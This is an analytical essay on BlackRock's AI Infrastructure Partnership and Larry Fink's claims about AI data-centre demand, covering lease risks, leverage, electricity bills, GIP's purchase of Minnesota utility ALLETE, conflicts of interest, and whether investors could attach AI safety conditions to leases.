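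In 2026 he gave solar a much larger role, because developers can build it quickly and its cost has fallen. He expected gas to remain essential, batteries to store solar power, and nuclear to matter later. That April he called solar alongside gas "the future" and said countries should make their own panels and batteries. China has much of the world's capacity to make both.

He also compares America with China. In July 2026 he said that China was building 100 gigawatts of nuclear power and close to 100 gigawatts of solar, while America was doing too little. A few weeks later he estimated that AI needs 70 gigawatts of power in the United States alone, according to Insider Monkey's *BlackRock (BLK) & NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*. At his figure of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, data centres using that much power would cost $3.5 trillion to $4.2 trillion.

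Fink accepts that household electricity bills are a problem. He warned in his 2025 letter that without enough investment, society would have to choose whether people or machines got the electricity, and that choosing machines would be wrong. In July 2026 he called voters' concern about prices "a legitimate issue". He argues that prices rise when demand outruns supply, so building faster should bring them down. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because power plants and transmission lines also cost money, and households can end up paying for them unless regulators charge the data centres. Fink did not explain how to divide the cost, saying only that states able to supply power without raising consumers' prices would be the winners.

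Fink strongly opposes a pause on building data centres. In July he said that state moratoriums left him "frightened" (Grabien, *BlackRock’s Larry Fink*). In October he said that a moratorium would put the United States into recession (Faridi 2026, *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns That Halting AI Data Center Construction...*). He also said that most fears about data centres came from misinformation, and that golf courses used more water than data centres.

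The power shortage can help investors as well as hurt them. A site that already has a grid connection is valuable because rivals can't easily get one, which helps a company like Aligned. If America added power capacity as quickly as Fink wants, some of that advantage would disappear.

### Fink's answers on a bubble

Fink said little about a bubble when AIP launched in 2024. In April 2025, he thought the United States was close to a recession or already in one, but he still expected massive long-term demand for data centres, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Larry Fink*.

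He answered the question directly but inconsistently on 14 October 2025. He began, "Well, there's a bubble in investing," and asked whether a bubble was necessarily bad, but later in the same answer he said he did not believe this was one. He said that most of the money would be well spent, that some investments would certainly fail, and that America needed the spending to lead in AI. The next day, AIP and its partners agreed to buy Aligned. Fortune's *BlackRock's $40 billion deal highlights the unstoppable AI data center gold rush* (2025) reported the deal alongside his remarks.

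In January 2026 he said there was no bubble "at all", though he expected "some classic bankruptcies and some extraordinary winners". He thought hyperscalers might misjudge revenue for a quarter or even a couple of years, but did not expect them to do so over five years. At BlackRock's infrastructure summit in March, he conceded that they "may in the short run overinvest". He said one or two bankruptcies were inevitable and that he was "good with that", according to Fortune (2026).

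By May he was arguing that AI was in the opposite of a bubble. He said America was short of power, computing and chips, and that demand was growing "much faster than anyone has ever anticipated" (Darmiento, 2026, *An AI Bubble?*). In July he said he worried that the country could not build fast enough.

Fink has moved from saying that some of the money will be wasted to saying that too little is being spent, though he still expects a few failures. A real shortage is good evidence that new data centres will find tenants soon, but weaker evidence about the next 20 years, because customers may want a great deal of computing at today's prices without ever paying enough to cover its full cost. When the July interviewer asked whether AI would earn enough to pay for the data centres, Fink replied that he was worried about computing being too expensive for small businesses, not about demand. He was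 also relying heavily on conversations with hyperscalers' executives, who know their order books better than anyone but have already committed enormous sums in the expectation that demand will last.

His tolerance for bankruptcies makes most sense for a diversified investor. In October 2025 he said that investors with diversified portfolios would be fine. A pension fund with a small stake in AIP fits that description, but AIP itself invests only in AI infrastructure. He now says a moratorium would cause a recession. If so, a sudden decision by a few hyperscalers to stop building could cause one too.

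## Where critics disagree, and what the evidence shows

### How far a data centre resembles an airport

Fink's promise of steady income depends on leases of 15 to 20 years. In February 2026, a month after he gave that figure, the rating agency Moody's said leases were getting shorter. They had traditionally run for 10 to 15 years, according to GlobeSt (2026), but Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle were negotiating shorter ones, often with options to renew, to match the life of the equipment in the data centers. CRE Daily's *Data Center Lease Risks Hidden From Tech Giants’ Books* puts the typical new lease at four to six years.

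Fink may be counting renewal options, or describing only the deals that BlackRock sees. A four-year lease with four renewal options lasts 20 years only if the tenant keeps renewing, and the tenant can leave or demand a lower rent if there is a glut of space when the first term ends.

Owners can ask for a residual value guarantee, a tenant's promise to cover some of the loss if the property is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta gave a guarantee of up to $28 billion alongside leases that start in 2029 and initially commit it to only about $12.3 billion. Meta judged a payout "not probable" and so recorded no liability. Such a guarantee makes a short lease much safer for the landlord, as long as Meta can pay.

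Moody's also found that a growing number of new projects can repay all their construction debt within the first lease term, according to Construction Dive. Repaying $70 of debt at 6% interest takes about $17 a year over five years but about $7 a year over fifteen, so these projects probably have long leases or very high rents. Repayment within the first lease protects lenders more than owners like AIP, who may need a second lease to make much of their profit.

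Airports can depend heavily on one or two airlines, but if one fails, another can usually take over its slots. The debt of a data centre with a single tenant is only about as safe as that tenant. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), wrote that a lease can carry an investment-grade rating if a strong hyperscaler signs or guarantees it, though the bonds may rate somewhat lower because of construction or refinancing risk. If the tenant is unrated and no hyperscaler fully backs it, the bonds are high-yield.

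The parts of a data centre also age at very different rates. The lifetimes below are rough estimates, and the one for chips is based on Moody's point that new leases match the equipment's life.

| Part | Useful life | Usual owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building | Several decades | Landlord, such as Aligned |
| Power and cooling equipment | About 15 to 30 years | Landlord, such as Aligned |
| Chips and servers | About 4 to 6 years | Tenant |

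Aligned therefore avoids the fastest losses, but new chips can need more power and cooling than an old building provides. Moody's warned that landlords' spending on updating ageing sites could reduce the cash that supports securitizations like Aligned's. Aligned says its cooling technology can handle dense computing and is part of a portfolio of over 50 patents.

The rating agency KBRA says tenants increasingly run the buildings and pay for replacements themselves. This makes the landlord's income steadier in the near term but can increase the risk that the property will be worth less when the tenant leaves.

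S&P Global (2026) partly supports the sponsors. It concluded in July that building AI data centres is more like developing industrial infrastructure than investing in technology. But its reasons were mostly risks, such as late power connections, volatile energy prices and too many sites in a few regions. These risks apply to Aligned, which probably still has much of its planned capacity to build. A finished data centre with a strong tenant resembles infrastructure while the lease lasts. Afterwards it is closer to specialized property, and GIP's record with airports and pipelines is a poor guide to what it will be worth then.

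### Whether demand will last

By February 2026 the five largest American hyperscalers had committed $662 billion to data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to the Moody's figures in Lichtenberg's *Moody's flags $662 billion risk* (2026). For AIP, this is better evidence of demand than a forecast, because the companies have signed contracts and most have large profits from other businesses. Some contracts are firmer than others, though. KBRA noted that tenants have gained wider rights to end a lease, give back space or transfer the lease to another company.

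The main doubt is about the AI companies that rent computing from the hyperscalers. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). In the third quarter, it had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

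OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing", and its third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier. Two flat months are weak evidence against growth like that. OpenAI's losses are more worrying, because it can pay for all the computing it wants only if investors keep covering them.

If OpenAI cut back, hyperscalers would still owe rent to landlords like Aligned and could pay it from advertising, software and ordinary cloud computing. The landlords would suffer later, when leases came up for renewal or new buildings opened without tenants. Neoclouds have less income from other sources, so they might stop paying much sooner. S&P Global called the data-centre market healthy but saw "typical ingredients for busts" in the rising competition, which could lead to heavier borrowing and inflated valuations.

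AIP's borrowing means that a modest fall in the value of its assets would cause a large loss for equity investors. With $30 of equity and $70 of debt behind every $100 of assets, a 15% fall in value, to $85, would halve the equity to $15, and a 30% fall would wipe it out. At BlackRock's El Paso venture with Meta, where debt may cover 86% of the cost, a 14% fall would wipe out the equity.

Lower rents can do the same damage. Suppose the $100 of assets earns $8 a year after running costs and the $70 of debt costs 6%. Interest takes $4.20, which leaves the owners $3.80, or nearly 13% on their $30. If the tenant then renews at a rent that cuts income to $6, the owners get $1.80, or 6%. Buyers who still want to earn 8% on the purchase price would now pay only $75, which leaves $5 of equity. The owners can wait for a recovery as long as the rent covers the interest and no loan falls due, but they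 are in trouble if a large loan comes due just after a tenant leaves.

Rising interest rates have weakened the financial case for these investments. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate for the first time since July 2023, and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds reached about 5.44%, its highest since 2004, Almazora reported. The 8% average yield that Ogunlesi cited gives investors about 2.5 percentage points more than those bonds, plus any gain on sale, for taking on debt and tying up their money.

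### GIP's purchase of a Minnesota utility

GIP has already been through a public fight over private ownership of the power supply. In July 2024 Minnesota Power, which serves 150,000 customers in north-eastern Minnesota, asked regulators to approve the sale of its parent company, ALLETE, to GIP and the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board (CPP Investments) for $6.2 billion. GIP would control 60%, and AIP was not involved.

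ALLETE argued that it needed the investors' capital to meet a state law requiring carbon-free electricity by 2040, according to KAXE (2025). Consumer groups feared higher bills and a slower move to clean energy. The attorney general's office and large industrial customers wanted regulators to approve the sale only if it would leave the public better off, while the buyers said the sale only had to do no harm.

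In July 2025, administrative law judge Megan McKenzie found that the sale failed both tests and recommended that regulators refuse it (Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings, *In the Matter of the Petition of Minnesota Power*, 2025). She found that the buyers had not shown that ALLETE needed better access to capital or that the sale would provide it. GIP and CPP Investments had not promised any money. Only a holding company had agreed to fund ALLETE's five-year plan, and it could do so by borrowing. McKenzie also noted that regulators could not undo an approval later and could seek penalties of at most $1,000 per violation.

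The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission voted 5–0 to approve the sale anyway on 3 October 2025. The commissioners thought that an estimated $200 million in lower rates and other benefits outweighed the longer-term risks, according to Tomich (2025) in *BlackRock’s $6.2B buyout of Minn. utility gets state approval*. The commission's conditions address some of McKenzie's objections better than others.

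| Objection | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Higher bills | $50 million in bill credits by 2032; profit rate capped at 9.78% until the end of 2030 |
| Weak enforcement | $250,000 for each failure to meet a service benchmark |
| Too much control by the owners | A board with a majority of independent members |
| No promise of capital from the buyers themselves | $50 million from the buyers towards a new clean-energy plan |

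The profit rate is the return on equity, the rate the regulator lets owners earn on the money they invest. Windtech International reported that the agreement also froze base rates for a year and cut the return from 9.78% to 9.65%, so the cap probably serves as a ceiling for later rate cases. The cap doesn't limit how much the owners invest. If they put more approved capital into power lines and plants, they earn the return on a larger sum, and customers pay for it.

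The sale closed in December 2025, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025). The Timberjay's *Minnesota Power seeks $1.34 million rate increase* reported that the utility asked on 3 November 2026 to raise its revenue by $134 million (the headline misplaces the decimal point). Residential rates would rise 17.8%, or about $24 a month for the average household. Hudson Kingston of CURE, a citizens' group that had taken part in the case, said the owners "didn't waste any time". If every customer gets the same amount, the $50 million in credits comes to about $333 each, which would cover a little over a year of the proposed increase.

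Minnesota Power attributed its requested rate increase to inflation, investment in the grid and the full or partial shutdown of two mines. Industry accounts for about two-thirds of its sales, so losing mines leaves other customers to cover more of its fixed costs, whoever owns the utility. The company also said bill credits would offset about 70% of an interim increase in 2027. The timing looks bad for GIP, but a publicly traded ALLETE might well have asked for an increase too. How much of the request regulators find justified will be better evidence than the timing.

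GIP may also profit from AI through the utility. On 30 October, four days before the rate request, the city of Hermantown approved a Google data centre in Minnesota Power's territory despite strong local opposition and three pending lawsuits, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026). Minnesota Power denied any link between the project and its rate request, and said state law requires such a large customer to pay its full cost of service. Regulators are still reviewing the contract.

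### Data centres and household bills

Fink argues that building more power supply will bring prices down, and evidence from the past decade gives him some support. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimated that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. They estimated that by 2024 the average customer's rates were about 6% lower than they would have been without the growth since 2019. Rates can fall because a grid has large fixed costs, and a big new customer can reduce everyone else's share of them if there is spare capacity.

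Data-centre developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres' effect on bills look better than it is. To get around this, Watten and colleagues predicted where data centres would go from the length of interstate highways planned for each state in 1947, after allowing for population and economic output. This works only if the old highway plan has no other effect on electricity prices, which is debatable. Watten works at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by power companies. Watten and colleagues also warned that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

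This seems to have happened in PJM, the grid that serves Northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States. PJM runs auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. According to Utility Dive (2026), PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions. The added cost came to about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the wholesale price, not counting any effect on energy or transmission costs. Much of it comes from data centres that don't exist yet, which accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive.

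Lapp (2026), speaking for Maryland's consumer advocate, argued that households were subsidizing data centres. He said Maryland customers were bearing $2 billion of the cost of new transmission lines, with little or no data-centre load to share it. Seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge in March 2026 to protect other customers from such costs. Lapp said the only way to honour the pledge in the capacity auctions was to exclude data centres that did not bring their own new supply.

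In a model of Texas, how much data centres add to household electricity costs depends partly on the rules for building power plants and sharing transmission costs. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined 371 announced projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, serving them raised household costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. The increase was only 0.92 cents when developers could build new gas plants near the data centres, but 1.87 cents when data centres did not share transmission costs.

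Fink is therefore right that more supply helps, but households can pay a good deal more before it arrives, as his critics say. Making data centres pay for the power lines they need would not fully protect households, because most of the modelled increase comes from the price of electricity itself.

### Whether BlackRock's roles conflict

BlackRock manages AIP and also holds large stakes in Microsoft and Nvidia for its clients, mostly through index funds. If Microsoft rents space from an AIP company, a higher rent helps AIP's investors and costs Microsoft's shareholders, and BlackRock works for both. BlackRock's own interest lies mainly with AIP, because private funds pay it much higher fees than index funds do. Those fees also give it a strong reason to recommend private funds to clients who might do as well in cheaper funds.

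BlackRock usually answers such concerns by saying that it is a fiduciary. American law requires investment advisers to act in their clients' interests and to disclose conflicts. Index funds also offer some protection, because their managers can't buy extra Nvidia shares to please a partner. Carried interest gives GIP's staff a reason to care about profits as well as fees, though they don't have to pay investors back for an ordinary loss.

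These safeguards do little to address conflicts among AIP's members. For example, Microsoft may become a tenant, which would give it an interest in low rents. Nvidia also helps finance its own market, so its sales are a less independent sign of demand.

The ALLETE case is the best public evidence of how GIP behaves when its interests differ from other people's. McKenzie wrote that confidential documents showed the buyers' intent to "pursue profit in excess of public markets through company control", which did not match their public statements. She also found that the buyers had improperly redacted relevant documents. During the hearing, they tried to replace an agreement on control of ALLETE's board with one drafted the night before. They said the original contained a drafting error, but she did not believe them.

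The commissioners still approved the sale, and there is nothing wrong with GIP seeking the high returns its investors expect. But McKenzie could order the buyers to hand over documents, and the Commission could make the board more independent. AIP's investors have to negotiate for protections like these themselves. Large investors such as the Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek can probably do that, but individual savers can't, and Fink wants to bring them into private markets.

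### Whether the money carries conditions on AI safety

When AIP, MGX and GIP announced in July 2026 that they had bought Aligned, they promised local jobs, a more resilient grid and support for American technological leadership. They set no public condition on how tenants develop, test or use AI. Leases and fund agreements are usually private, so an investor could have negotiated such a condition without announcing it.

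A landlord could write such a condition into a lease, for example by requiring a tenant to publish safety tests of its most powerful models or to let outside inspectors examine them. Enforcing it would be much harder. Hyperscalers increasingly control the buildings they rent, and a landlord has no ordinary way of knowing what runs on a tenant's chips. The tenant may also rent those chips to hundreds of other companies. If the tenant has a right to transfer the lease, the condition would also have to bind any company that takes it over.

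A clause letting the landlord end the lease over a safety breach would also cost the landlord money. Lenders accept a large amount of debt on a data centre because they expect the rent to arrive whatever happens to the tenant's AI products. The clause would make the rent less certain and the debt more expensive. A tenant could refuse it and go to another landlord, though the shortage of sites with power gives landlords more leverage than usual.

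Public authorities have attached conditions to the sale of ALLETE and to Google's data centre in Hermantown. Minnesota's conditions on the sale covered electricity bills, service and jobs. For the data centre, Google agreed to limit building heights, monitor nearby wells and set up a $210 million arrangement for decommissioning the site.
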